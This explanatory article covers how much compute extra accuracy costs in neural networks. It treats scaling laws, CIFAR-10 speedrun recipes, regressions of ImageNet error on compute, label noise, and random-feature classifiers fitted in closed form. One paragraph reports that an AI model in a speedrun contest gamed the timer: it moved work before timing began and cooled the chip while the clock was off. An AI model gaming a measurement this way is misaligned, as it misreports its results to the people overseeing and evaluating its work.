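# What Extra Compute Buys: Scaling, Algorithmic Efficiency and Simple Baselines in Neural Networks

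## What is being compared, and in what units?

A neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples by adjusting a large set of numbers. Training one can take an enormous amount of computation, and networks trained with more computation usually make fewer mistakes. Researchers describe the regular part of this relationship with scaling laws, formulas that give the expected score for a given amount of computation, data or network size. Much simpler methods often score nearly as well with very little computation, so comparing the two requires knowing how much more computation the further gains take.

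The MNIST collection holds 60,000 images of handwritten digits for training and 10,000 for testing. McDonnell, Tissera and colleagues (2015), in *Fast, Simple and Accurate Handwritten Digit Classification by Training Shallow Neural Network*, classified them with a network whose middle layer of 15,000 units they never trained. Each unit's weights came from a random pair of training images, cropped to a random patch. They fitted only the last layer, by solving a single equation. The job took about 15 minutes on a laptop, and the network classified about 99% of the test digits correctly. The best deep networks in their comparison got between 99.4% and 99.6%.

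The lower-compute method came within about half a percentage point. The extra compute that a point or two can require is easier to see on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny colour photographs in ten classes. Jordan (2024), in *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU*, tuned three training recipes for it. The one that reaches 94% accuracy takes 3.6 × 10^14 arithmetic operations. Reaching 95% takes 1.4 × 10^15, about four times as many, and 96% takes 7.2 × 10^15, another factor of five. All three finish in under a minute on one graphics chip, so the extra compute is easy to accept here. The multiples matter because similar ones occur in far larger training runs.

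### Counting the work

A network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. The weights are the network's parameters. Layers between the input and the output are hidden layers, and a deep network has many of them.

Training usually starts from random weights. The program runs a batch of examples forward through the layers and computes a penalty for how wrong the outputs are. It then works backward through the layers to find the gradient, which lists how much a small change in each weight would raise or lower the penalty. Gradient descent moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the penalty, then repeats this with the next batch, often many thousands of times.

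The unit of account is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on real numbers. For a language model, which learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, give a short derivation. On the forward pass each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass costs about twice as much, another 4. With N parameters and D training tokens, training compute is therefore

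C ≈ 6 × N × D.

The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines for the EU's AI Act, gives the example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. Its training compute is 6 × 3.8 × 10^9 × 3.3 × 10^12, or about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

The rule is approximate because it leaves out the computation that grows with the length of the text a model processes at once, which is small for most large models but never zero. For Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, the rule gives 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP, while *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) gives 5.76 × 10^23. That gap of about an eighth is small compared with the uncertainty over models whose developers publish little. For those models, analysts multiply the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and the fraction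 of that speed they think the run achieved. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which documents a public database of AI models, gives even its most confident class of estimates an error band of a factor of three either way, so a claimed 1.5-fold saving between two such models is well within the margin of error.

The European Commission's count of training compute excludes exploratory experiments that teach the developers something but never update the final model. The count is therefore no higher for a recipe that took hundreds of failed attempts to find than for one that worked the first time, which probably favors elaborate methods over simple ones. Running the finished model is counted separately, and Epoch AI estimates that it takes about 2N FLOP per token. Compute also differs from time. Phillip Isola explained in an MIT lecture on scaling laws that twice the compute can mean twice the hours or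 twice the chips in parallel.

The heaviest step in the digit classifier, multiplying a table of 15,000 by 60,000 numbers by its own transpose, takes about 2.7 × 10^13 FLOP on a laptop. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed under the AI Act to carry systemic risk, which brings extra duties for its provider. The first model that Epoch AI estimated at over 10^26 FLOP, more than a trillion times the laptop computation, was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025.

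### Error, loss and perplexity

The usual measure in classification is the error rate, the share of test examples a model gets wrong; accuracy is the share it gets right. Both should be compared with random guessing, which gets some examples right by chance. With 1,000 equally common classes, random guessing is wrong 99.9% of the time. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) found in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* that image networks stayed near that error rate until they had roughly 25 training images per class.

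Cross-entropy loss, the standard measure for language models, accounts for how sure the model was, which an error rate does not. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next, and the loss is the average penalty over unseen text. The penalty is 0.69 for a probability of one half, 2.30 for one tenth and 4.61 for one hundredth. The unit is the nat; dividing by 0.693 converts nats to bits.

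Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A loss of 2.30 gives a perplexity of 10, which means the model is about as unsure as someone choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Lowering the loss by 0.1 therefore lowers perplexity by about 10%, whatever the starting loss. Losses per token are comparable only on the same text split into the same tokens, and Kaplan and colleagues warn that the constants in their formulas depend on the vocabulary for this reason.

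No model can bring the loss to zero, since text is partly unpredictable even to a perfect reader. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* puts this as an exact identity: the loss equals the entropy of the next token given its context, plus the average distance (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) between the true probabilities and the model's. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, name the two parts the irreducible and the reducible loss. Hoffmann and colleagues split the reducible part again, into a penalty for having finitely many parameters and a penalty for having seen finitely many tokens:

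loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β,

where E is the irreducible loss and the fit to real training runs supplies all five constants.

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) defines a separate loss floor for each context length, and the floor falls as the context grows. A method that looks back only two words therefore has a higher floor than one that reads the whole page, however much data it gets. Because of the floor, halving the reducible loss lowers the total loss by less than half. If the loss is 3 and the floor is 2, halving the reducible loss brings the total down to 2.5, a fall of a sixth.

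### The power law and the price of halving

Over wide ranges, measured error or loss tends to follow a power law. Writing C for compute and k for a constant,

error = k × C^(−a).

The number a is the scaling exponent. Solving the formula for C gives the compute needed to reach a target error, C = (k / error)^(1/a). Halving the error therefore multiplies the compute by 2^(1/a), which does not depend on k. If part of the error is irreducible, the formula applies to the rest.

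| Exponent a | Fall in error when compute doubles | Compute to cut error by a tenth | Compute to halve error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29% | 1.2 times | 4 times |
| 0.15 | 10% | 2 times | about 100 times |
| 0.05 | 3.4% | 8 times | about a million times |

The lower rows are the realistic ones. Classical learning theory often predicted an exponent of 0.5 or 1 for error against the number of training examples, but Hestness and colleagues measured 0.07 to 0.35 on real tasks. For error against compute, Jordan's three recipes give an exponent of about 0.14, and Kaplan and colleagues found about 0.05 for the loss of language models (fitted without a floor). Confusing the exponents for data and compute can make an estimate of the resources needed wrong by orders of magnitude.

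This arithmetic explains much of why the last few points of accuracy take so much compute. With a = 0.15, going from 50% to 51% accuracy reduces the error by a fiftieth and takes about 14% more compute, while going from 98% to 99% halves the error and takes about 100 times as much. The learning process is the same in both cases, but the curve looks flat near the top when the vertical axis shows accuracy. Plotting error against compute on logarithmic axes gives a straight line with slope −a.

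Hestness and colleagues, however, describe the power law as only the middle of three regions. With too little data, the model does little better than guessing, and with enough data, the curve flattens as the model approaches the irreducible error. An extrapolation is therefore reliable only if it stays within the middle region. Their own runs on real tasks had not yet reached the third region, which they had seen only in toy problems.

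### Moving along the curve, shifting it, bending it

Using more compute with the same method moves the result along that method's curve. A better method has a different curve, which can differ from the first in two ways.

A shift lowers k and leaves a unchanged. The new line runs parallel to the old one, so the new method needs the same fraction of the old compute to reach any given error. Hestness and colleagues saw shifts like this when they varied the amount of training data. On text split into characters, two training procedures, plain stochastic gradient descent and a variant named Adam, gave exponents of 0.094 and 0.095, with Adam's curve about 5% lower. When a curve is this shallow, a small difference in error corresponds to a large difference in data, so that 5% is worth about 1.7 times as much data.

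A bend raises the exponent. Going from 0.05 to 0.06 would cut the compute needed for a halving from about a million times as much to about 100,000 times. The saving over the old method would also grow by a factor of about 1.6 for every tenfold increase in compute. At small scale, the new method might show no advantage or even do worse. Hestness and colleagues found no change of architecture or optimizer that produced a bend, though they left open whether handling the data differently might.

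To tell whether a new method shifts the scaling curve or changes its slope, we need several runs of each method at different sizes. Jordan notes that the 2011 record on CIFAR-10 was 80.5% accuracy, and that the method behind it used 26 times more FLOP than his recipe needs to reach 94%. Since compute went down, the improvement came entirely from better methods. But the 2011 result is a single point, so we can't estimate the older method's slope from it.

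### What "95% of the performance" can mean

Suppose 90% of messages belong to one of two classes, and a deep network sorts them with 99% accuracy while a simple method reaches 94%.

The simple method is 94% accurate, which is 95% of the network's 99% accuracy, but it makes six times as many errors. Relative to a coin toss, which gets 50%, it achieves 44 of the network's 49 points of improvement, or 90%. Relative to putting every message in the more common class, which gets 90%, it achieves 4 of 9 points, or 44%. If error fell as a power of compute with an exponent of 0.15, reducing it from 6% to 1% would require roughly 150,000 times the compute to gain the last 5% of the network's accuracy.

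All of these are correct, and which one is useful depends on the purpose. Someone who has to fix each mistake cares about the ratio of errors, while someone asking whether the simple method learned anything should use the lazy rule as the baseline. The result also depends on which network the simple method is compared with. The digit classifier reached 99.4% of the accuracy of the best network on McDonnell and colleagues' list while making two and a half times as many errors, but it roughly tied with LeNet-5, a deep network from the 1990s, on both measures.

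Loss leaves even more room for choice, because it has no natural zero point. A model that gives every token equal probability, with the 50,257-token vocabulary Kaplan and colleagues used, has a loss of 10.8. If a simple model reached a loss of 5 and a deep one reached 3, the simple model would have made 74% of the deep model's improvement. Measured in perplexity, which falls from 50,257 to 148 for the simple model and to 20 for the deep one, it would have made 99.7% of the improvement.

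## How much compute does one more point of accuracy cost in image recognition?

Jordan's three CIFAR-10 recipes are unusually easy to compare because one person tuned them all for the same images, chip and timing rules. On a single Nvidia A100 graphics chip, they reached 94% accuracy in 3.83 seconds, 95% in 10.4 and 96% in 46.3. Compiling the code in advance cuts the time for 94% to 3.29 seconds without changing the mathematics. Andrej Karpathy reported in 2011 that a human sorting the same pictures also reached 94%.

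To get from 94% to 95%, Jordan raised the number of passes over the training images from 9.9 to 15 and widened the network's layers. The 96% recipe uses 40 passes and even wider layers. It also adds a layer to each of the network's three blocks, and it adds shortcuts that carry the signal past some of the layers. Finally, it blanks out a random square in each training image, a technique called Cutout, to keep the network from relying on any one detail.

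Longer training alone would not have reached that accuracy. The 94% network reaches 94.65% after 20 passes, 94.82% after 40 and 94.87% after 80, so the last doubling of compute adds only 0.05 points. With Cutout, the same network does more than a point worse at 10 passes (92.8%) but better at 80 (95.2%). Each recipe gains less as training gets longer, so keeping the compute needed per extra point low requires changing the recipe as the budget grows.

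### The slope

Between the 94% and 96% recipes, the error falls by about a third, from 5.99% to 3.95%, while the FLOPs rise twentyfold. In a power law through those two points, compute is proportional to error to the power −7.2, so halving the error takes about 150 times as much compute. The 95% recipe lies close to the same curve. For time in seconds, the exponent is only −6, so halving the error takes 64 times as long. Time rises less than compute because the larger networks perform more operations per second, about 156 trillion for the 96% recipe against 94 trillion for the 94% one.

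If the line continued, it would take 8 times as much compute to go from 96% to 97%, 18 times as much to go from 97% to 98%, and 150 times as much to go from 98% to 99%. Three recipes spanning two points of accuracy are too few to support a forecast that far out, but they give a sense of how quickly the compute needed for each extra point grows.

### Faster recipes

The largest saving in the 94% recipe came from a layer whose weights Jordan did not train. He computed them from the statistics of tiny patches of the training images, which cut the time from 18.3 seconds to 8.0. Methods that leave nearly all their weights untrained do much less well on these images, as a later section shows. Five smaller changes to the starting weights, training procedure and image handling then cut the time to 3.83 seconds.

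The records have since improved. Jordan's *CIFAR-10 Airbench*, the project's code page, lists 94% accuracy in 2.59 seconds and 2.9 × 10^14 FLOP, using a new rule for updating the weights called Muon. It also lists 96% in 27.3 seconds and 3.1 × 10^15 FLOP, using a form of data filtering. ResNet-18, a standard network, needs seven minutes and ten times the FLOP to reach 96%.

The line between the two newer records is flatter. Compute scales as error to the power −5.9, so halving the error takes about 60 times as much compute. This may not be a real bend in the curve, because the two records use different tricks. The original 96% recipe, which Jordan built by enlarging the 94% recipe, may also have had more room for improvement.

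AI systems now do some of this tuning. The company Hiverge holds the record for reaching 94% accuracy, at 1.98 seconds. In *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, Fulcrum gave three AI models Hiverge's recipe as a starting point. Only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 beat it, by training on smaller images at the start. Its submission would have claimed 1.766 seconds, because it had moved some of the work to before the timer started. It had also let the chip cool for a minute while the timer was off. Fulcrum included the moved work in the timing, removed the tricks and ran the recipe another 200 times, which gave a time of 1.828 seconds.

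The AI agents in *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) cut the training time needed to reach 96% accuracy from 26.4 to 25.1 seconds, partly by skipping progress checks and shortening training from 45 passes to 42. One earlier attempt took almost the same time but reached only 95.956%, just short of the target.

All of these times are short by historical standards. When the teaching and research group fast.ai entered a speed competition in 2018, the leading entry took a little over an hour to reach 94%, according to fast.ai's *Training Imagenet in 3 hours for USD 25* (2018). That is about 2,000 times as long as Fable's recipe takes, though some of the difference is due to hardware. The latest records are reported in seconds without a FLOP count, so they can't be used to extend the compute curve. The 1.828 seconds also excludes the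 100 million tokens that Fulcrum allowed for each search.

### The argument for a fourth power

Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, tried to measure how much compute greater accuracy requires across the whole field. They first argue from theory that deep networks benefit from having more parameters than training examples, so the number of parameters must grow at least in proportion to the number of examples. Training compute is proportional to the product of the two, so it grows at least with the square of the number of examples.

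Statistical theory also implies that the root mean squared error, a measure of how far predictions typically miss, generally falls no faster than one over the square root of the number of examples. Halving the error therefore takes at least four times the data, which requires sixteen times the compute. If performance is defined as one divided by the error, compute rises at least as the fourth power of performance.

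Thompson and colleagues call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and its exponent of four depends on how error is measured. Image classifiers are scored on their error rate, which a footnote in the 2020 version relates to mean squared error rather than root mean squared error. Mean squared error can fall in inverse proportion to the number of examples, in which case the same steps give an exponent of two. The argument therefore supports the claim that compute rises steeply with accuracy better than it supports any particular exponent.

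In the same version, Thompson and colleagues ran a small simulation of a prediction problem with 1,000 possible factors, of which only ten mattered. A model given only those ten needed 15 observations to reach a level of performance that a model given all 1,000 reached after 1,500. Adding a penalty that pushes useless factors towards zero cut the 1,500 to 175, but saved much less compute. A model given nine correct factors and one wrong one learned quickly and then stopped improving, because no amount of data could make up for the missing factor. A simple method can need very little data and compute if its designer picked the right features, but its accuracy is limited if one is missing.

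### What published models show

The main test used ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Thompson and colleagues gathered published models, plotted the logarithm of each one's error against the logarithm of its compute, and fitted a straight line. They did this in 2020 and repeated it in the 2022 version of *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, using more papers and a different measure of compute.

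| | 2020 version | 2022 version |
|---|---|---|
| Papers examined, all tasks | 1,058 | 1,527 |
| Compute measured as | operations in one pass through the network | operations in the whole training run |
| Fitted power, with 95% interval | 9 (7 to 13.9) | 12.1 (10.6 to 14.1) |
| Compute to halve the error | about 500 times | about 4,400 times |
| Share of variation explained | 43% | 71% |
| Fitted power, using hardware and running time | about 14 | 10.8 |

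The 9 and the 12 measure different things, so the rise doesn't show that accuracy came to need more compute in two years. The earlier measure counts the compute for one pass through a network. The 2022 measure also accounts for the number of training images and how many times each was used, which can both grow along with the network. In 2012 AlexNet, the network that set off the deep learning boom, trained on two graphics chips for five or six days. By 2020 Meta Pseudo Labels was using 2,048 cores of Google's AI chips for 11 days.

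The estimates for other tasks changed considerably. The power for object detection went from around 50 to 16. For named-entity recognition (finding names in text), it went from around 50 to 37, with an interval from 20 to 200. The 2022 figures are based on only 20 models for object detection and 12 for named-entity recognition, too few to estimate a slope precisely.

Jordan's power of about 7 is well below all the ImageNet figures. Thompson and colleagues object in general to slopes taken from a single family of models, since a family can appear to scale well just because its small members are bad. The published versions of one network, NASNet, imply a power of 5.3. Extending that trend to the compute of one of the largest vision models gives an error of 6.85%, more than two points better than anything achieved at the time. The objection is a good one, but it doesn't fit Jordan's recipes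 very well, because he tuned the small one hardest and enlarged it afterwards, which if anything should make his power look too high.

### Three weaknesses in the regressions

Few papers report how much compute they used. Thompson and colleagues found 208 ImageNet models, with operation counts for 80, hardware details for 36 and both for only 11. On CIFAR-10, they had usable data for one of 94 models. Although only 36 ImageNet models had hardware details, the ImageNet regression on hardware has 104 observations, close to the number from pooling the two kinds of estimate. This matters because the projected costs appear to use that regression's exponent.

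Because the data are scattered, the answer also depends on the direction of the regression. Regressing error on compute estimates the error to expect from a given amount of compute. To estimate the compute to expect behind a given error, which is the question here, we need to regress compute on error. The two fits have different slopes, whose product is the share of variation explained. For the 2022 figures, the reverse regression implies a power of about 8.7, compared with 12 in the published fit. For the 2020 figures, it implies about 3.9, just under the supposed theoretical minimum.

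Errors in the compute estimates flatten the published line, which makes the power too high. Errors in the measured error rates flatten the reversed fit, which makes the power too low, so the true value is probably somewhere in between. For the 2022 data, that range means halving the error rate takes anywhere from about 400 to 4,400 times as much compute.

Later models have better methods as well as more compute. When Thompson and colleagues added the year to the regression, three years of better methods were worth about ten times the compute, and the power rose from 12 to 15.5. The compute needed to match AlexNet has also been falling. So the power is roughly 12 when methods improve along with compute, and roughly 15.5 when methods are held fixed. But the year is a crude measure of method. If the best ideas came from the teams with the most chips, which seems likely, no regression of this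 kind can cleanly separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute.

### The forecasts, six years on

Thompson and colleagues used their fitted lines to estimate the cost of reaching error rates that nobody had achieved. They wanted to show how much more efficient the methods would have to become, and they did not expect anyone to spend the projected amounts.

| ImageNet error | Compute, 2020 version | Cost | Compute, 2022 version | Cost |
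|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best at the time (11.5%, then 9.0%) | 10^23 FLOP | $1 million | 10^23 FLOP | $1 million |
| 5% | 10^28 FLOP | $100 billion | 10^26 FLOP | $1 billion |
| 1% | 10^37 FLOP | $10^20 | 10^33 FLOP | $10^16 |

These figures come from the power law. An exponential curve fitted the data about as well, but in the 2022 version it put the compute for 1% error at 10^92 FLOP, which is 10^59 times the power law's estimate. The existing models therefore give little basis for estimating how much compute 1% error would take.

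In 2022, a network called CoCa reduced the error to 9.0%. The 2020 line implied that going from 11.5% to 9.0% would take about 30 times the compute, but the 2022 table lists 10^23 FLOP for 9.0%, the same amount the earlier table listed for 11.5%. Both entries look like points read off a fitted line and rounded to a power of ten, so the comparison is loose. Still, it suggests that the 2020 line was too steep, and the 2022 revision lowered the projected compute for 5% error by a factor of 100.

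The 5% target is harder to judge. Some training runs now exceed 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3's was the first, but Grok-3 is a language model, so training it doesn't test the forecast. The strongest classifier tested in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) was EVA-02, which the paper describes as the best-performing model on ImageNet. It got 9.9% wrong on the 625 classes used. That is close to the 2022 record on the full set, and the labels may be one reason.

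### The floor under the error rate

*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) relabelled ImageNet's validation images, which researchers use to score models, and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. For example, a photograph of a suspension bridge was labelled "pier". A third of the images had more than one valid label, and 3.8% showed nothing from any of the 1,000 classes.

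If some of the error can't be removed, a regression that ignores this will overstate the compute needed to reduce error. Suppose the error can never go below 5%, and the part above 5% follows a sixth-power law. The fitted line would show roughly a seventh-power law around 40% error and a twelfth-power law around 10%. A 5% floor would be enough on its own to explain the difference between a slope like Jordan's and the ImageNet slope.

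Only labelling mistakes without a pattern set a true floor on the error rate. Many of the mistakes in ImageNet's labels do follow a pattern, which a network trained on those labels can learn. This is how EVA-02 scores 90.1% on the original labels, although 12% of them are wrong and a perfect recogniser should score only about 88%. In a rough check using figures from Kisel and colleagues, on images where the new annotators rejected the old label and chose another, EVA-02 still gave the rejected label about 61% of the time. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, did so about 38% of the time.

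With corrected labels, GPT-4o's accuracy rises from 76.4% to 82.4%, while EVA-02's stays at 90.0%. The corrected scores aren't strictly comparable with the old ones, because the new scoring is more lenient (it accepts any valid label) and the annotators could see suggestions from other models as they worked. On images with a single label that both sets of annotators agree on, EVA-02's error is 3.6%, below the 5% target, though these are presumably the easier images.

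Very low error on the original labels is an odd target, because reaching it can require a network to reproduce labeling mistakes. If 12% of the labels are wrong, a network with 5% error must reproduce at least 7 of every 12 mistakes, and a network with 1% error must reproduce at least 11 of every 12.

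## How close do random features with a closed-form fit come to a trained network?

Nearly all the compute in Jordan's recipes goes into gradient descent. McDonnell and colleagues built a digit classifier without it, using random hidden weights and fitting the last layer in closed form, by solving a single equation. This method is about as accurate as an early deep network on handwritten digits but falls well behind on colour photographs. The versions that nearly match a network on photographs need far more compute than training one does.

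### The method

The n training examples, each a list of d numbers (784 pixel values for an MNIST digit), form the rows of a table X.

1. Draw a table R of random weights, with d rows and one column for each of M hidden units.
2. Multiply X by R and pass every entry through a non-linear function g. The result is the table of hidden values, H = g(XR).
3. Write the labels as a table Y, with a row for each example and a column for each class. Put a 1 in the column of the correct class and a 0 everywhere else.
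4. Solve for the output weights: W = (HᵀH + λI)⁻¹HᵀY.

A new image goes through the same random weights and the same function. Multiplying its hidden values by W gives one score per class, and the prediction is the class with the highest score.

The equation in step 4, where I is the identity matrix, gives the W that minimizes the sum of the squared differences between HW and Y, plus λ times the sum of the squared weights. This total is a bowl-shaped quadratic function of W with a single lowest point, so setting its gradient to zero gives a set of linear equations. Solving them directly doesn't require choosing a learning rate or a number of training passes. The λ term, called a ridge penalty, keeps the weights small, which limits overfitting, where a model fits quirks of its training examples that new examples don't share.

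The non-linear function keeps the network from collapsing into a linear function of the pixels and lets each hidden unit respond to a different combination of them. Coates, Lee and Ng (2011), in *An Analysis of Single-Layer Networks in Unsupervised Feature Learning*, note that a very large number of such combinations can make classes easier to separate with a linear rule, regardless of how the weights were chosen.

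Researchers have independently invented the method several times, and McDonnell and Vladusich (2015) trace versions of it back to 1992 in *Enhanced Image Classification With a Fast-Learning Shallow Convolutional Neural Network*. Guang-Bin Huang and colleagues named theirs the "extreme learning machine" in 2004, and McDonnell's group uses that name.

Another line of work began with kernels, which are functions that measure how similar two inputs are. A kernel machine scores a new input by adding up its similarities to the training examples, each multiplied by that example's weight. Those weights can also come from a single equation, but the equation involves a table of similarities between every pair of training examples, and the table's size grows with the square of the number of examples.

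Rahimi and Recht (2007), in *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines*, avoided the table by multiplying each input by random weights and taking sines and cosines of the results. They proved that, for many common kernels, multiplying two inputs' features and summing the products approximates the similarity between the inputs, and that the approximation improves as the number of features grows. They also tried features that sort inputs into randomly placed bins. On 522,000 records of forest land, the bins gave 2.2% error after 25 minutes of training, while an exact kernel machine took 44 hours to reach the same error. The sines and cosines gave 11.6% after 71 minutes, so results depended heavily on the choice of random features. Rahimi and Recht later called the general approach "random kitchen sinks".

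Their result also means that as the number of random features goes to infinity, the network becomes a kernel machine, so the accuracy of the corresponding kernel shows how accurate random features of that kind can get.

### Handwritten digits

McDonnell and colleagues tried several ways of drawing the hidden weights. For each method below, they trained ten networks with 15,000 hidden units each.

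| How each unit got its weights | Average MNIST error | Best of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights, limited to a random rectangle of the image | 1.48% | 1.36% |
| Images from one class, added with random signs | 1.45% | 1.28% |
| Difference between two images from different classes | 1.33% | 1.26% |
| Images from one class added with random signs, cropped to a rectangle | 1.10% | 1.03% |
| Difference between two images, cropped to a rectangle | 0.99% | 0.90% |
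| The two cropped networks, combined by a small third one | 0.87% | 0.83% |

LeNet-5, the deep network from the 1990s, had an error of 0.95%. The averages are the fairer comparison, since picking the best of ten by test score uses the test answers. On average, the best single network has a slightly higher error than LeNet-5, and the combined one has a slightly lower error.

These weights are not entirely random. The better ones are derived from labelled training images, and the cropping builds in the knowledge that neighbouring pixels belong together, though no unit's weights are adjusted in response to the network's errors. Training times barely differ between the different kinds of weights, so this shaping adds almost no compute while reducing the amount needed to reach a given accuracy.

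Adding hidden units reduces the error but takes more compute. Earlier networks with weights from signed sums of images had 3.55% error with 1,000 units and 1.52% with 7,000. By the count in the next part of this section, the larger network took about 24 times the compute, or about 13 times for each halving of the error. That is much less than the factor of 150 for Jordan's recipes on CIFAR-10, but the gains soon shrink. Going from 7,000 units to 15,000 takes more than four times the compute, and the average error is still 1.45%. Beyond about 15,000 units, McDonnell and colleagues found that the network kept improving on its training images but stopped improving on new ones.

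They lowered the error further by adding shifted, rotated and stretched copies of the training digits. With 25,000 hidden units, this brought the average error down to 0.62%, but the run took much longer. They also tried ten rounds of gradient descent on the hidden weights, which helped small networks considerably but made little difference with 12,800 units.

Training took 15 minutes with 15,000 units, under a minute with 3,200 and 12 seconds with 1,600. The same method also reached 94.76% accuracy on NORB-small, a set of stereo photographs of toys in five classes, after the researchers shrank each picture to 13 by 13 pixels. That was within three points of the record at the time.

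### Harder images

McDonnell and Vladusich then put a layer of fixed filters in front of the random layer. Convolution compares each filter, which is a small pattern, with every position in the image. Pooling averages the responses over small neighbourhoods, which makes the result less sensitive to exactly where something appears. They still fitted only the weights of the last layer.

| Data set | Training images | Closed-form error | Best published error then |
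|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 0.37% | 0.39% |
| NORB-small | 24,300 | 2.21% | 2.53% |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 604,308 | 3.96% | 1.92% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 24.14% | 9.78% |

The published errors are for methods that added no distorted copies of the images. The closed-form method made slightly fewer errors on the first two sets, but twice as many as the best network on house numbers and two and a half times as many on CIFAR-10.

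For every dataset except MNIST, the filters came from OverFeat, a network trained on ImageNet, so the features were partly trained, and the compute used to train OverFeat wasn't counted. But hand-drawn filters and random patches of the training images did only about one point worse. On MNIST, simple bar and corner filters worked best, and a network with 40 filters and 6,400 hidden units got more than 99.5% of the digits right after about four minutes of training. Training took just under an hour on CIFAR-10 and eight or nine hours on the house numbers.

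### Counting the operations

A method that trains in minutes on a laptop may still need more than a tiny fraction of a deep network's compute. We can check this for 60,000 MNIST images and 10,000 hidden units.

| Step | Formula | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden values H | 2 × n × d × M | 9.4 × 10^11 |
| HᵀH | n × M² | 6.0 × 10^12 |
| HᵀY | 2 × n × M × 10 | 1.2 × 10^10 |
| Solving the equations | M³ / 3 | 3.3 × 10^11 |
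| Total | | 7.3 × 10^12 |

This fits just under 10^13 only if the program computes half of HᵀH, which is enough because the matrix is symmetric. Computing all of it brings the total to about 1.3 × 10^13. With the 15,000 units it took to match LeNet-5, the total is 1.6 × 10^13 even when the program computes only half.

LeNet-5 has about 341,000 connections. At about 6 FLOP per connection, training takes 2 million FLOP per image. Its designers trained it for 20 passes over the 60,000 images, which took about 2.5 × 10^12 FLOP. LeNet-5 therefore used about a third of the compute of the 10,000-unit fit, and less than a sixth of the compute of the 15,000-unit fit, which matched its accuracy.

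LeNet-5 needs only about 60,000 adjustable weights because it reuses the same small filters across the whole image. The random-feature network has 150,000 fitted weights, plus a random weight matrix with nearly 12 million entries, most of which the cropping sets to zero.

So on MNIST, random features match an early deep network but use somewhat more compute. They use a "tiny fraction" of the compute only when compared with larger networks. A network with a hundred times LeNet-5's connections, trained for 100 passes, would use 1.2 × 10^15 FLOP, about 170 times as much as the 10,000-unit fit. If it got 99.5% of the digits right, the extra compute would have added half a percentage point of accuracy.

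The closed-form fit needs less tuning and often less time. Its main step is one large matrix multiplication, which computers do efficiently. McDonnell and colleagues cite an earlier result in which a network with one hidden layer took at least 81 minutes of gradient descent to reach 98%, though on different hardware.

### Small colour photographs

Raw pixels are a poor starting point for photographs. Coates and colleagues quote an accuracy of only 37.3% for a classifier working directly on CIFAR-10's pixels. A dog can appear anywhere in the frame, and weights tied to particular pixels have to deal with each position separately. Their own system looks for the same small patterns everywhere:

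1. Cut random 6-by-6 patches from the training images, even out their brightness and contrast, and remove the correlations between neighbouring pixels (a step called whitening).
2. Sort the patches into 1,600 clusters with k-means, a procedure that alternates between assigning each patch to the nearest cluster centre and moving each centre to the average of its patches. This step uses no labels.
3. At every position in an image, measure the distance from the patch there to each centre. The feature for a centre is the amount by which it is closer than average, or zero if it is farther away.
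4. Add up each feature over each quarter of the image, and fit a linear classifier to the totals.

This reached 77.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and 79.6% with 4,000 clusters. No earlier published result was higher, and a two-layer deep network had reached 78.9%. Seemingly minor details mattered as much as the choice of learning algorithm. Moving the patch two pixels at a time instead of one lowered accuracy by at least three points, and moving it four pixels lowered it by at least five.

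In *The Importance of Encoding Versus Training with Sparse Coding and Vector Quantization*, Coates and Ng (2011) tested whether the clustering was needed. They used 1,600 unmodified random patches from the training images instead, with a simple threshold on each response. This gave 79.1% accuracy on the test images, compared with 80.1% for the best learned set of the same size and 81.5% for 6,000 learned patterns. In cross-validation (repeated tests on held-out training images), weights made of pure noise reached 73.2%, compared with 78.1% for random patches.

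Most of the increase from 37% to 79% therefore came from the design of the system, and learning the patterns added only about one percentage point. Both papers fitted the last layer with a support vector machine, which finds its weights step by step rather than in closed form. That fit also has a single best solution, so a closed-form fit would probably give similar results.

Simple methods also involve a trade-off between compute and accuracy. On a harder version of the toy photographs, Coates and Ng got 93.6% accuracy with random patches and the threshold, and 95.0% with the same patches and a more elaborate way of computing the features. The simple version took an hour on 40 processor cores, and the elaborate one took more than seven hours.

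By the same counting method as before, computing the random-patch features for all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images takes about 1.3 × 10^13 FLOP, and a closed-form fit to the resulting 12,800 features per image would add about 9 × 10^12 FLOP. The total of 2.2 × 10^13 FLOP is about a sixteenth of what Jordan's 94% recipe uses, but the random-patch method makes three and a half times as many errors.

A trained network can also run on a smaller compute budget. Extending Jordan's curve down to 2.2 × 10^13 FLOP gives an error of about 9%. The actual error would probably be higher, since this budget is far below that of the smallest run he measured, but it would have to be more than twice as high before random patches matched it.

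McDonnell and Vladusich's CIFAR-10 result compares even less well with a trained network. With 40,000 hidden units and about 44,000 filter responses per image, it took roughly 2.8 × 10^14 FLOP to reach 76% accuracy. Jordan's recipe reaches 94% with a similar amount of compute, 3.6 × 10^14 FLOP.

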